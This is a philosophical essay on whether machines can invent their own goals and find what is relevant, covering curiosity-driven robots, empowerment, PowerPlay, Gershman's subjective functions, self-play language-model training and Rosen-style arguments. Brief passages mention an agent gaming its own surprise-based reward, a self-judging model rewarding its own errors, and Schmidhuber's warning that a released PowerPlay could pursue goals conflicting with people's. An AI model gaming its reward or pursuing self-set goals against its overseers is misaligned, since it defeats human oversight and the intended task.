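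But self-maintenance may be too common to give a system objectives. People crossing a lawn tend to walk where the grass is already worn, which keeps it worn, and the path disappears if they stop using it. Habits persist in much the same way, but it would be odd to say that the path succeeds when someone walks on it. A defender can answer that a habit, unlike the path, belongs to an agent with a body to maintain. That difference is relevant, but it means the habit alone does not supply the norm.

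Bad habits raise a further difficulty. A smoking habit lasts only if the smoker keeps smoking, so each cigarette is a success by the habit's standard, even if the man smoking it is trying to quit and counts it as a failure. His wish to quit may depend on other habits, such as playing football with his children, and the stronger set of habits may determine what he does. But their strength can't determine which goal is his own, because he could smoke for the rest of his life and want to quit the whole time.

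## Can an agent learn or invent its own tasks?

Habits may help explain why old goals persist, but people also take up new ones, as children often do. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. In one, there were pencils on a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that a child had to jump. Most children told to get a pencil took an easy one, but when the experimenters suggested making a game of it, children tended to jump for a high one. In another experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral of tape and coloured dots. Every child told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

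The second group walked further than they needed to for the stickers, but their route was efficient if their goal was to follow the spiral. They seem to have added a standard of their own, since nobody had told them that stepping off the tape was a mistake. The experimenters did suggest playing, though, and a spiral on the floor is a strong hint to follow it.

Researchers have tried to get machines to do something similar. They usually give the machine a general motive that isn't tied to any particular task, and then see what it does.

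### Learning progress

The simplest way to make a robot curious is to reward it for finding things it cannot predict. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, point out that such a robot would stare for hours at a television showing only "snow". Rewarding it for a drop in prediction error from one moment to the next is no better, because the robot could alternate between watching the snow and closing its eyes. Its error would drop each time it closed them, although it had learned nothing.

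Their system compares the robot's recent errors with its earlier errors *in similar situations*, and the difference is its *learning progress*. With some invented errors between 0 and 1:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the snow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Keeping its eyes closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hitting a toy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A robot that seeks learning progress will hit the toy, and will move on when its predictions stop improving. It also has to learn which situations are similar, starting with a single predictor for all situations. Once a predictor has stored more than 50 examples, the system splits it in two so that outcomes vary as little as possible within each half. Each half keeps its own record of errors.

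Oudeyer and colleagues put a dog-like Sony robot on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite and swing a leg. It could sense whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. At first it moved at random, and then it spent most of its time looking around. Later it bit and hit in all directions, and eventually it bit the first toy and hit the second. During some periods, it directed the right action at the right toy 30 times as often as a robot moving at random.

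Each run with the real robot took hours, so in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. In every run, the simulated robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy. In 78 per cent of runs, it went through a period of repeatedly hitting the other. It completed the full sequence, from looking around to mastering both actions, in 34 per cent.

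Nobody had programmed the robot to bite a toy, so this is good evidence that a general motive can lead to specific, organised behaviour. It is less clear that biting the toy was a task *for the robot*, because a task needs a standard by which some outcomes count as failures. The robot's only standard was learning progress, and biting was one way of making it. If the robot missed the toy and its predictions improved as a result, the miss met that standard as well as a successful bite would have.

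### Keeping options open

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different motive, *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with examples in which people prefer the state that lets them do more. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no wine in the house. Most would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and in prison.

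An agent's empowerment in a state s measures how much its next few actions can affect what it senses afterwards:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the sequence of actions, S′ is what the agent then senses, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much you can learn about one from the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart.

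Suppose a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions, and we look two steps ahead:

| Position | Squares it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large room | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Locked in a single square | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that seeks empowerment will leave the corner without being told to. It will ignore television snow, because its actions cannot affect it. It will also avoid its own destruction, after which it could affect nothing. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution produced animals that behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have no specific goal, since selection cannot prepare an animal for every situation separately. They acknowledge that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

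*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of reward. Empowerment therefore can't explain why an agent uses the options it has. A robot that seeks only empowerment has no reason to leave the middle of a room, where it has the most options. Similarly, empowerment gives someone a reason to own a corkscrew but no reason to open a bottle. It also doesn't explain why people give up options on purpose, for example when they make a promise or have a child.

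In 2024 Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed a motive that makes an agent *use* its options. Their agent tries to spread its behaviour over the widest possible range of future paths, or sequences of actions and states. They measure this range by its entropy and discount later steps. For example, an agent that always chooses with equal probability among four actions whose outcomes are certain gains 2 bits of entropy per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 20 bits if the agent survives forever, but only 5.42 bits if it starves after three steps. The agent will therefore look for food, although it gets no reward for eating. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that their simulated agents showed behaviour resembling dancing, hide-and-seek and a simple form of altruism.

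This explains restlessness better than empowerment does, but it explains persistence less well. A girl who practises the same piano piece every evening for a month could be doing many other things instead. The practice may give her more variety later, but many people who learn one piece never learn another.

### The simplest problem it cannot yet solve

The system in Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, invents explicit tasks, each with its own test of success. PowerPlay has a program for solving problems and a list of the tasks this program can already solve. It searches for a new task *and* a change to the program at the same time, and it accepts the pair if it can show that:

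- the old program cannot solve the new task
- the changed program can solve it
- the changed program can still solve every task on the list

The search accepts the first pair that passes. It favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so the new task is usually one of the easiest that the program can't yet solve. Suppose the program has learned to reverse three-letter words. Reversing *lamp* may be a suitable next task if the program memorised a few examples, but not if it learned a general method, because then it can already reverse *lamp*. A new task can also be to solve an old one faster or with a shorter program.

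PowerPlay's tasks fit the definition of a task better than the robot's biting does, because each has a test that the program can fail and has to keep passing. Schmidhuber mentions early experiments in which neural networks often reused parts of old skills in new ones, so the invented tasks can build on each other.

He admits that because the system always takes the easiest step, a long series of easy tasks may keep it from learning a hard one. He expects powerful programs to run out of easy tasks fairly soon, because each general method solves many of them at once. He hopes that invented skills will help with tasks that people set, as a child's play seems to help at school, but acknowledges that they could also slow the system down.

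A further difficulty is that a task only has to be new and easy to find. Learning to sort buttons by number of holes would be as good a task as learning to recognise a friend's face if both took equally long to find and check.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman asks how an agent could choose its own reward function, and treats this choice as a second decision problem on top of the usual one. The lower problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent gets a reward of 1 at its goal and 0 everywhere else. In the upper problem, the actions are choices of goal, and the state includes the current goal and facts about the agent, such as what it has learned. Gershman calls the value function of the upper problem a *subjective function*, because two agents in the same place can value the same goal differently.

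Dividing the problem makes planning easier, since an agent that has settled on a goal can ignore the others. But it may stick with a poor goal, as people often do.

In a narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as good as any other. Gershman suggests five reasons to prefer some of them:

- the agent comes to master a wide range of goals and doesn't cycle among a few
- it pursues goals that it can achieve now, and moves on promptly once it has achieved them
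- it can mostly reuse calculations that it already makes in pursuing a goal
- it can't easily cheat, for example by deciding that everything is wonderful
- its behaviour doesn't depend much on how the designer describes the state, such as whether hunger is part of it

An agent that chose goals by their value would fail on the first count, because it would choose the nearest achievable goal again and again. Gershman proposes that it should choose by *expected prediction error*. The prediction error at each step is

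δ = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state) − (estimated value of this state)

It is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated. The score for a goal is the expected sum of these errors, with later ones discounted:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

When we add the errors up, the estimates for all the later states cancel out, which leaves

U = V − V̂

Here V is the true value of the current state under the agent's policy for reaching that goal, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of V.

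Suppose the goal is two steps away, γ is 0.9 and the run ends at the goal. The true value of the starting state is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If the agent's estimates are all 0, its only surprise is 1 at the goal, which is discounted to 0.81 at the start. If it later estimates 0.3 for the starting state, 0.6 for the next and 1 for the goal, the first surprise is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24, the second is 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the third is 0. With discounting, they add up to 0.24 + 0.27 = 0.51, which is 0.81 − 0.3.

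| Goal | True value | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable and new | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Partly learned | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Fully learned | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Unreachable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated | 0.81 | 0.90 | −0.09 |

The agent loses interest in goals it has mastered, ignores those it can't reach and avoids those likely to turn out worse than expected. It doesn't get stuck on random events, because good and bad surprises cancel out if its estimates are right on average. Many earlier systems treated both good and bad surprises as interesting, so they could spend a lot of time in unpleasant places.

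The agent also gains nothing by deciding that every state is rewarding, since it would come to expect the rewards and its errors would fall to 0. But if it could keep its estimate at 0 after mastering a goal, it would score 0.81 every time it returned to that goal. Gershman replies that an agent that learned more slowly would get less value. This reply works if the agent needs accurate estimates to find its way, but not if it can forget how good a goal was and still remember the route.

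A more serious problem is that the agent does not know V. Its best guess at V is its own estimate, which gives every goal a score of 0. To choose a new goal, it must predict where its estimates are too low. Oudeyer's robot had to keep a record of its errors for a similar purpose. Gershman recognises that the agent must anticipate its errors, and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. But this extra predictor makes it harder to claim that the agent mostly reuses calculations it already makes.

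Some facts about people fit the proposal well. They get used to good fortune, often prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one even if the total is lower, and tend to choose tasks at which they are improving. Gershman also uses the proposal to explain why people sometimes avoid information and sometimes seek it. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons chose an option that gave them food half the time over one that always did, as long as a coloured light showed them in advance whether food was coming. On Gershman's account, people who avoid the test have estimates that are too high, so they can expect bad surprises, while the pigeons' estimates are too low. An account that can assume either error could fit almost any choice, so it needs independent evidence about the estimates. There is a little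 for the pigeons, which make this choice mainly when there is a long delay between the light and the food. That delay could plausibly lower their estimates.

Gershman suggests that the children jumped and followed the spiral because the results were less predictable and taught them more about their own abilities. This may well explain why they wanted to do *something* new, but not why they followed the spiral instead of hopping backwards to the box, because goals that are equally new and equally far away get the same score. He also cites examples from the *Guinness Book of World Records*, including a man who cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds. Many other feats would have been as surprising, but he did this one at a national window-cleaning competition.

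### Goals from other people

Most people get a large share of their goals from games, jobs and stories that existed before them. Window cleaning, for example, can be a sport only because other people have agreed on the size of the windows and what counts as clean. Curiosity might lead people to such goals in the first place. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) propose that children discover communication by exploring and playing. They tested the idea with a robot that sought learning progress, placing it among objects, only some of which communicated.

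Cédric Colas and colleagues built an agent in 2020 that takes its goals from language. It moves around a simulated playground while a partner describes what it has just done, such as making an animal grow. The agent stores each description as a goal and learns to judge for itself whether it has achieved that goal. It also recombines words into goals that nobody has mentioned. After hearing about growing animals, it may set itself the goal of growing a plant. In this world, animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. By pursuing its imagined goal, the agent learned to bring plants water. Some of the goals it invents are impossible, such as growing a piece of furniture.

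In later work, Colas and colleagues drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that much of a child's thinking begins as conversation with other people. They argued that artificial agents should likewise learn from language and culture, which would give them more abstract goals than they could find by moving objects around.

This helps answer the question that Gershman's score leaves open. A girl may take up chess rather than some equally novel game because her grandfather plays it. If we trace the goal back from him, we need not reach one person who invented chess, because its rules changed gradually over centuries, much as English developed without a first speaker. Culture can therefore produce goals that no individual designed. But the players at every stage already wanted something, such as company or a good contest, so culture explains how people's goals became so varied better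 than it explains why they had any.

### Agents that set their own exercises

In 2025 Richard Sutton proposed OaK ("options and knowledge"), an architecture in which an agent creates its own subproblems. The agent picks out features of its experience that seem useful and makes each one a target. For a robot that collects cans in an office building, one feature might be standing in front of the lift. The robot learns to get there without losing too much reward, learns what usually follows, and uses this knowledge to plan. The agent keeps the subproblems that turn out to help.

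The designer does not have to think of the lift, which is an advance on giving the robot a list of subgoals. But the subproblems all serve one fixed main reward, so they are derivative goals in Wang's sense, although the robot finds out that they are useful by trying them. OaK is also more a plan than a finished system, and Sutton says it needs better methods for neural networks to keep learning without forgetting what they know.

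In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own exercises and learn from them. Each exercise has a program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers. To start the process, the researchers supplied one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged.

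The same model plays both roles. As solver, it gets a reward for a correct answer. As proposer, it gets a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

If the solver tries an exercise eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. The reward is therefore highest for exercises that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty.

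They then tested the models on standard sets of coding and mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the 48.6 scored by the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training used only code. Some models trained on human-made mathematics problems had higher mathematics averages, up to 45.8. With Llama, training on human-made problems also worked better, giving an overall average of 20.5. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code, which is presumably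 where they learned what an exercise looks like.

Later systems tried to do without Python. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in 2025, one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the problems got harder, the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from about four fifths to under two thirds. A model that both invents its own problems and determines which answers count as right may therefore reward its own mistakes. SPICE, also from 2025, draws its problems from documents that the solver cannot see, so the answers have a source outside the model.

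### The designer's higher-order objective

One could object that all these systems still pursue a designer's objective, only at a higher level. The designer no longer writes "bite the toy" but writes "make learning progress", and the robot bites the toy because of that. The designers also decide a good deal besides the motive:

| System | What the designer fixes |
|---|---|
| Playground robot | The measure of progress, the sensors and the possible movements |
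| Agent that seeks empowerment | Which sensations count and how far ahead to look |
| PowerPlay | The test for accepting a task, the possible tasks and programs, and the search method |
| Gershman's agent | The list of possible goals and the score for choosing among them |
| Absolute Zero | The three kinds of exercise, the checker and both rewards |

These choices can change what the agent pursues. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains, the sensor in an empowerment model determines which parts of the future the agent tries to control. Suppose the robot on the grid can sense only which room it is in. In the middle of a large room, nothing it does in two steps changes what it senses, so its empowerment there falls from 3.70 bits to 0. Its empowerment is 1 bit in a doorway between two rooms, so the robot now heads for the door, though its motive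 is still empowerment.

The objection is therefore right about where the highest standard comes from. Gershman's division into two decision problems doesn't avoid the objection because, as he points out, one can always rewrite them as a single problem with a fixed reward and a larger state. Hamidi and Deacon look to *novelty search*, which they describe as free of objectives. The program looks for solutions unlike those it has already found, so it has no fixed target, but somebody has to decide how to measure novelty. Two walking robots might count as different because they end up in different places or because they move their legs differently, and the search will go in different directions depending on which measure is used.

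Even then, the designer need not have chosen the individual tasks. A teacher who tells a class to write about anything they like sets the assignment, but the pupils choose their topics. The system may even choose tasks the designer doesn't want. Schmidhuber warns against releasing a general version of PowerPlay onto a computer network, because nobody could easily predict which problems it would invent, and they might conflict with what people want.

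But the pupil may keep reading about pigeons after she has handed in her essay. Children often start something out of curiosity and continue because they have come to care about it. Most of these systems don't allow for that change. The playground robot leaves the toy when it stops learning from it, and Gershman's agent drops a goal it has mastered unless its designer adds some weight for value as well as surprise. PowerPlay must remain able to solve its old tasks, but it returns to one only to improve on it or to check that it can still solve it.

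### Is human curiosity any different?

People did not choose their curiosity either. Natural selection probably favoured it, as the simulated birds with a taste for novelty suggest. If an agent's tasks could not be its own when its highest standard came from outside, people would have no tasks of their own. So the fact that designers set the machines' highest standard is not enough to show that the machines' tasks belong to the designers.

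Evolution has no intentions, unlike the designer of a machine, so a curious child isn't carrying out anybody's plan. But that doesn't by itself make the curiosity her own. If a memory fault made a cleaning robot circle the table, nobody would have planned that either, and circling the table still wouldn't be the robot's own objective.

The child's stake in the outcome seems more important. If she explores the stove, she may burn her hand, and her curiosity has to compete with hunger, fear and the wish for company. The playground robot had only one motive, and nothing happened to it if it learned badly. Some engineers have added other motives, but they also decide how much each one counts. Someone who thinks that a body's organisation constitutes its tasks can say that the child's curiosity is her own because it is part of how she stays alive. This account works well for exploring a stove,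 but it is harder to apply to pursuing a record for cleaning windows.

People can also turn against their own curiosity. A man who spends his evenings reading about celebrity divorces may decide that he would rather not be curious about them. Gershman's agent can't do this, because it chooses every goal using expected surprise and has no other standard for judging expected surprise itself. The man can judge his curiosity by another standard, such as his wish to spend more time with his daughter, but on another occasion he could question that wish too. He may have no highest standard that always stays the same. His brain may still follow some fixed rule in revising his goals, which a theorist could write as one enormous reward function. But this wouldn't show that he has had a single objective all along, because almost any orderly process could be described that way.

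Gershman mentions the decision to have a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. His model allows a mother's goals to change, but she would still choose them by expected surprise. Yet parents keep getting up at night for a child long after it has stopped teaching them anything. The model's weight on value would give a mother some reason to return to a goal she has mastered. But reaching any goal is worth 1 in this model, so the weight cannot explain why getting her child back to sleep matters more to her than any other familiar goal that is just as close.

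## Could a program work out what is relevant?

Every machine in the last section chose among goals, sensations or exercises that its designer had made possible. Jaeger and colleagues argue that all programs have this limitation and that organisms do not. If they are right, no improvement in programming could give a machine an organism's ability to find what is relevant.

They distinguish between small worlds and large ones. Chess is a small world, because the board, the pieces and the rules include everything that can matter to a game. A kitchen is part of a large world. A saucepan is for cooking, but it can also catch a leak, serve as a drum or trap a wasp, and nobody could list all its possible uses. A simulated saucepan has only the properties that a programmer gave it.

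Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, works within a vocabulary of symbols and rules that somebody has defined beforehand.
2. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to an organism.
3. Before an agent can solve a problem by following rules, it has to frame the problem, which means settling on a goal and on the features and actions that count.
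4. Organisms do frame problems, and they keep doing so as their situation changes.
5. Framing is therefore not an algorithmic process.

Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why nobody could write the list. There may be infinitely many features, because we can always divide the world more finely. Relevant features also have no property in common, and we cannot work out one from another. These reasons are weaker than they look. A program can add whole numbers without a list of the infinitely many possible sums, and a spam filter can work well even though spam messages share no single property. The saucepan is a harder case because we do not know what kinds of use to allow for.

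### Goals, actions and affordances

To explain how organisms frame problems, Jaeger and colleagues use the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an *affordance*, something that the surroundings offer an agent. An open door offers a way through, and a closed one is an obstacle. Affordances also depend on the agent. Water is like syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has to bore its way through, while a porpoise in the same water has to deal with currents and turbulence.

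On their account, an agent's goals, its possible actions and its affordances continually shape one another. The agent notices what its surroundings offer, commits to one goal and picks an action it expects to help. The action changes the surroundings, which can create new goals or make old ones pointless. Goals may also conflict, as when a bacterium finds sugar and a poison in the same direction.

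A girl who can't swim has to walk around a lake. Once she learns to swim, the lake becomes a way to reach an island, and she may decide to go there. On the island she finds driftwood and starts building a raft, which requires knots she hasn't yet learned. A list of her goals, actions and affordances written before she could swim would probably have left out the raft. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that such lists can't be complete, because each step helps create the possibilities for the next.

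Computers can handle mutual influence. Biologists routinely simulate foxes and rabbits whose numbers affect each other. A program can also add items to a list as it runs, as PowerPlay does with its tasks. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the new items are only combinations of symbols the program already had. But the girl also used the eyes and hands she already had to see the driftwood and tie the knots. To show that she did something no program could, Jaeger and colleagues would need to show that her raft was not also a new combination of old abilities.

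### What they concede about simulation

Jaeger and colleagues accept that organisms obey the known laws of physics and that computational explanations have had empirical success. They also accept that a program can approximate some aspects of how an organism works and mimic the process of finding what is relevant. They deny only that a program could capture this process completely. In their view, people who call the brain a computer have confused a simulation with the thing it simulates.

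Yet they also call it a "pipe dream" to hope for purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people. That conclusion does not follow from the claim about completeness, because they set no limit on how good an approximation could become. Weather forecasts, for example, keep improving even though no program predicts every gust of wind.

It also matters what we want the simulation to do. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a program that simulates someone doing addition really does add. Selecting the facts that bear on a question seems more like addition, since a program that imitated it well enough would give us the right facts. Having something at stake may be more like the storm, in that a program could simulate it without having it. Jaeger and colleagues argue separately that an algorithm wants nothing, so nothing is good, bad or relevant *for it*. That argument would apply even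 to a program that selected facts perfectly, but it depends on their account of what gives organisms goals, and it doesn't support the claim that computation can't select the relevant facts.

### From "no complete theory" to "no algorithm"

If nobody can list everything that might matter to an organism, then no formal theory can specify what is relevant in every possible situation. This doesn't rule out an algorithm that does what the organism does, because the organism doesn't have such a theory either.

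Jaeger and colleagues say that all organisms, including bacteria, find what is relevant, but they also describe a bacterium's responses as evolved habits with very little flexibility. An *E. coli* cell may meet countless chemicals in countless combinations, but it has only a few kinds of receptor, and a short program can reproduce the rule that governs its tumbling. The cell gets by with a small fixed repertoire even though its world is too large to list. Because its responses are built in, it also avoids Dreyfus's regress.

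A defender could plausibly say that the flexibility comes from evolution, which gives later bacteria new receptors that nobody could have predicted. But then a single bacterium does nothing that an algorithm couldn't. The argument works only if some organisms go beyond any fixed vocabulary within their own lifetimes. People are the best candidates, so the question is whether a program could revise its categories as they do.

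A program connected to sensors at least has a great many categories it could use to work out what is relevant. A camera with only nine pixels, each black or white, can produce 2⁹ = 512 images. If a category is any set of images, there are 2⁵¹² possible categories, or about 10¹⁵⁴. The designer fixes the pixels but does not have to think of the categories, and the program can drop a category that proves useless and try another. Nobody has to put all the saucepan's properties into the program, because the real saucepan is in front of the camera. A robot that sees rain collecting in the pan could find a use its designer never considered.

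The designer's choice of sensors still sets limits, since a camera that detects only visible light can't detect heat. Human eyes can't see heat either, but people detect it with instruments, and a program can use the readings of an instrument too.

In the late 1950s, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed electric currents through a solution of metal salts, so that metal threads grew between the electrodes. He rewarded the device with more current when it responded to sound, and it grew threads that were sensitive to sound, although he had not given it a microphone. A system can therefore acquire a new sense without being alive. The case also partly supports Jaeger and colleagues, because the new sense came from the physical properties of the threads and not from a program. Pask also set the standard himself when he chose to reward responses to sound.

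### How far the comparison with Gödel goes

Jaeger and colleagues compare their argument to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel proved, roughly, that in any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof. Jaeger and colleagues ask why we should expect the whole world to be easier to formalise if mathematics cannot be completely formalised.

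This is reasonable as a warning against overconfidence. But Gödel defined formal systems exactly and showed how to construct an unprovable statement for each one. Relevance has no similarly exact definition, and Jaeger and colleagues do not construct a situation in which every algorithm must miss a relevant feature.

Computers can prove many theorems despite Gödel's theorem, which shows that no single system can prove every arithmetical truth. Similarly, the claim about lists might show that no single method can find everything relevant in every situation. Organisms don't have such a method either. Moths circle lamps until they are exhausted, and detectives overlook pollen counts. An incompleteness result would separate organisms from programs only if organisms could do what it shows programs cannot.

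### Rosen's circle

Jaeger and colleagues take another argument for incompleteness from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's *Life Itself* (1991). Rosen revived Aristotle's four kinds of cause. For a loaf of bread, the flour is the material cause, the baker is the efficient cause, the recipe is roughly the formal cause, and feeding people is the final cause. A bakery makes bread but not its baker. Rosen held that an organism, by contrast, is *closed to efficient causation*, meaning that whatever makes things inside it is also made inside it. Closure of constraints is a similar idea.

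Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out Rosen's model as three equations:

| Equation | Rosen's name for the process | Rough biological meaning |
|---|---|---|
| f(A) = B | Metabolism | The cell's machinery, f, turns nutrients, A, into a network of products, B |
| Φ(B) = f | Repair | A further process, Φ, uses those products to rebuild the machinery |
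| B(f) = Φ | Replication | The products act on the machinery to make Φ |

Without the last equation, we would have to ask what makes Φ, then what makes that, and so on forever. Rosen stops the regress by making B both a product of metabolism and the maker of Φ.

Rosen concluded that no computer could fully model an organism, because the organism's parts depend on one another in a circle. We need Φ and B to work out f, B and f to work out Φ, and f to work out B. He argued that a computer model has to represent the parts as separate states of a machine, and that a closed circle of separate parts leads to an infinite regress. The machine would never finish, and he counted a process as simulable only if some machine could finish computing it.

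The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr brought this model closer to real cells in 2021. In his *fabrication-assembly system*, a cell makes the chains of molecules that become its proteins. These chains can fold and fit together only in the right internal conditions, such as a suitable acidity and salt concentration. Proteins in the membrane maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves, and the cell has to make these proteins too. So fabrication, internal conditions and transport each depend on the other two.

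Hofmeyr also includes formal causes in the model. A mutation can change an enzyme's form while the cell still makes everything that does its work. Organisms can therefore vary and evolve even though the circle of makers is closed.

He also points out a *starting problem*, since no part of such a system can begin to work unless the others are already working. Living cells avoid it because each one begins as a piece of an earlier cell. The first cells must have arisen in some other way, so the problem is a serious one for explaining the origin of life. It isn't obviously a problem for a programmer, who can put all the parts in place before starting the simulation. Similarly, a stone arch can't stand until its last stone is in, so builders support it with a wooden frame until then.

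### Computing the circle

A circular definition can have a definite answer. The equation x = x/2 + 3 defines x in terms of itself, and the solution is 6. Mathematicians call 6 a *fixed point* of the operation "halve and add 3", because the operation leaves it unchanged.

Mossio and colleagues solve Rosen's equations in this way. They use the *lambda calculus*, a notation for computation in which any expression can be a function, an input or a result. In this notation, λx.(x + 1) is the function that adds 1, and fA means f applied to A. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

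f = ((fA)f)(fA)

So f must be a fixed point of G = λx.((xA)x)(xA). The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that produces a fixed point for any function, since YG = G(YG). Setting f = YG therefore solves the equations, and B and Φ follow from f. Any lambda calculus expression is a program in the standard sense, so the circle alone does not prevent computation.

However, a computer that tries to run this particular f unfolds the definition forever and never returns a result. Mossio and colleagues reply that the theory of computation has always included programs that do not halt. They offer their solution only as proof that one exists, and say there are unlimited others.

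Some of the others do halt. Three very short programs are enough:

- B takes any input and returns a program that always returns that input
- f ignores its input and returns B
- Φ ignores its input and returns f

If we give A to f, we get B. If we give f to B, we get Φ, a program that always returns f. If we give B to Φ, we get f. All three equations hold, and every step finishes.

These programs are very poor models of a cell, because a process that produces the same thing from any input is not a metabolism. They show that Rosen's equations are easy to satisfy on a computer and that the equations capture little of biology. Mossio and colleagues want programs with a plausible biological meaning, and they doubt that the replication equation has one as it stands. If Φ corresponds to nucleic acids such as DNA, the cell needs enzymes to make Φ but does not make it out of enzymes.

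Rosen's defenders also say that his definitions are *impredicative*, meaning that they define something by reference to a collection that includes it, and that no algorithm can handle such definitions. Mossio and colleagues answer that the equations are circular but not impredicative in the logician's sense. They add that impredicative systems can be computable, and that some programming languages are based on such systems.

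### A simulation that doesn't build its computer

Defenders of Rosen can give a better answer using his distinction between a simulation and a model. For Rosen, a model must have causes that correspond to the causes in the thing it models. A living cell makes the ribosomes that assemble its proteins, but when a computer runs the three programs, none of them makes the processor that executes them. Mossio and colleagues accept this point and agree that life is not computable in Rosen's sense of "model". They claim only that a computer can simulate the circle.

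The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) likewise treats it as uncontroversial that organisms make their own catalysts, and finds the confusion in the logic Rosen used to close the circle. A program that does not build its own hardware may lack whatever self-production gives a cell, but it does not need to build its hardware to find the relevant documents in a library.

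Rosen's equations also leave out time, which is where much of the paradox comes from. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of what they are made of. Enactivists, who explain cognition by an organism's bodily activity in its surroundings, sometimes rely on the argument, but Korbak points out that they can't accept either assumption. In a real cell, today's enzymes help to make tomorrow's. We can write this as

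f(tomorrow) = Φ(today) applied to B(today)

and do the same for B and Φ. Nothing now has to exist before itself, and a computer can calculate one day after another.

Jaeger and colleagues try to go beyond this dispute by arguing that it makes no sense to ask whether organisms are computable if nobody can completely formalise them. On this view, a program that solves Rosen's equations hasn't computed an organism. That is fair, and the three short programs illustrate it well. But the argument then depends mainly on the claim that an organism's world can't be listed, and the circle no longer adds much to it.

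Mossio and colleagues also suspect that a full model of life might not be computable because the inside of a cell is turbulent, and in a chaotic system small errors grow quickly. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ that doubles at every step reaches about 1 after 50 steps. They admit that there is no formal proof that this puts life beyond computation. Chaos may well prevent anyone from predicting exactly what a particular cell will do. But two real cells that start out almost alike will also diverge, and both may find food, so a program could do what cells do without matching any one of them molecule by molecule.

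### Computation with a body

Some researchers accept the critics' claims about bodies but reject their claims about computation. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that software has no behaviour of its own, because the hardware that interprets it determines what it does. The same string of bits can play music on one machine and do nothing on another. He calls treating software as a separate mind "computational dualism", and proposes describing an agent as part of its environment from the start.

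Bennett begins with the possible states of the world and treats a fact as the set of states in which it holds. A body can register or bring about only some facts, and these form its vocabulary. A task consists of situations described in that vocabulary, together with the responses that count as correct. Learning means finding a rule that fits the correct responses seen so far and also works in new situations.

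Usually many rules fit the examples. Bennett recommends the *weakest*, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. Suppose a toddler has burned her hand on a glowing hotplate. "Never touch a glowing hotplate" and "never touch anything in the kitchen" would both have prevented the burn, but the first rules out much less. A weak rule leaves out restrictions that the examples do not require, so choosing it also discards what is irrelevant. Bennett reported in 2023 that, in experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest rule generalised correctly between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

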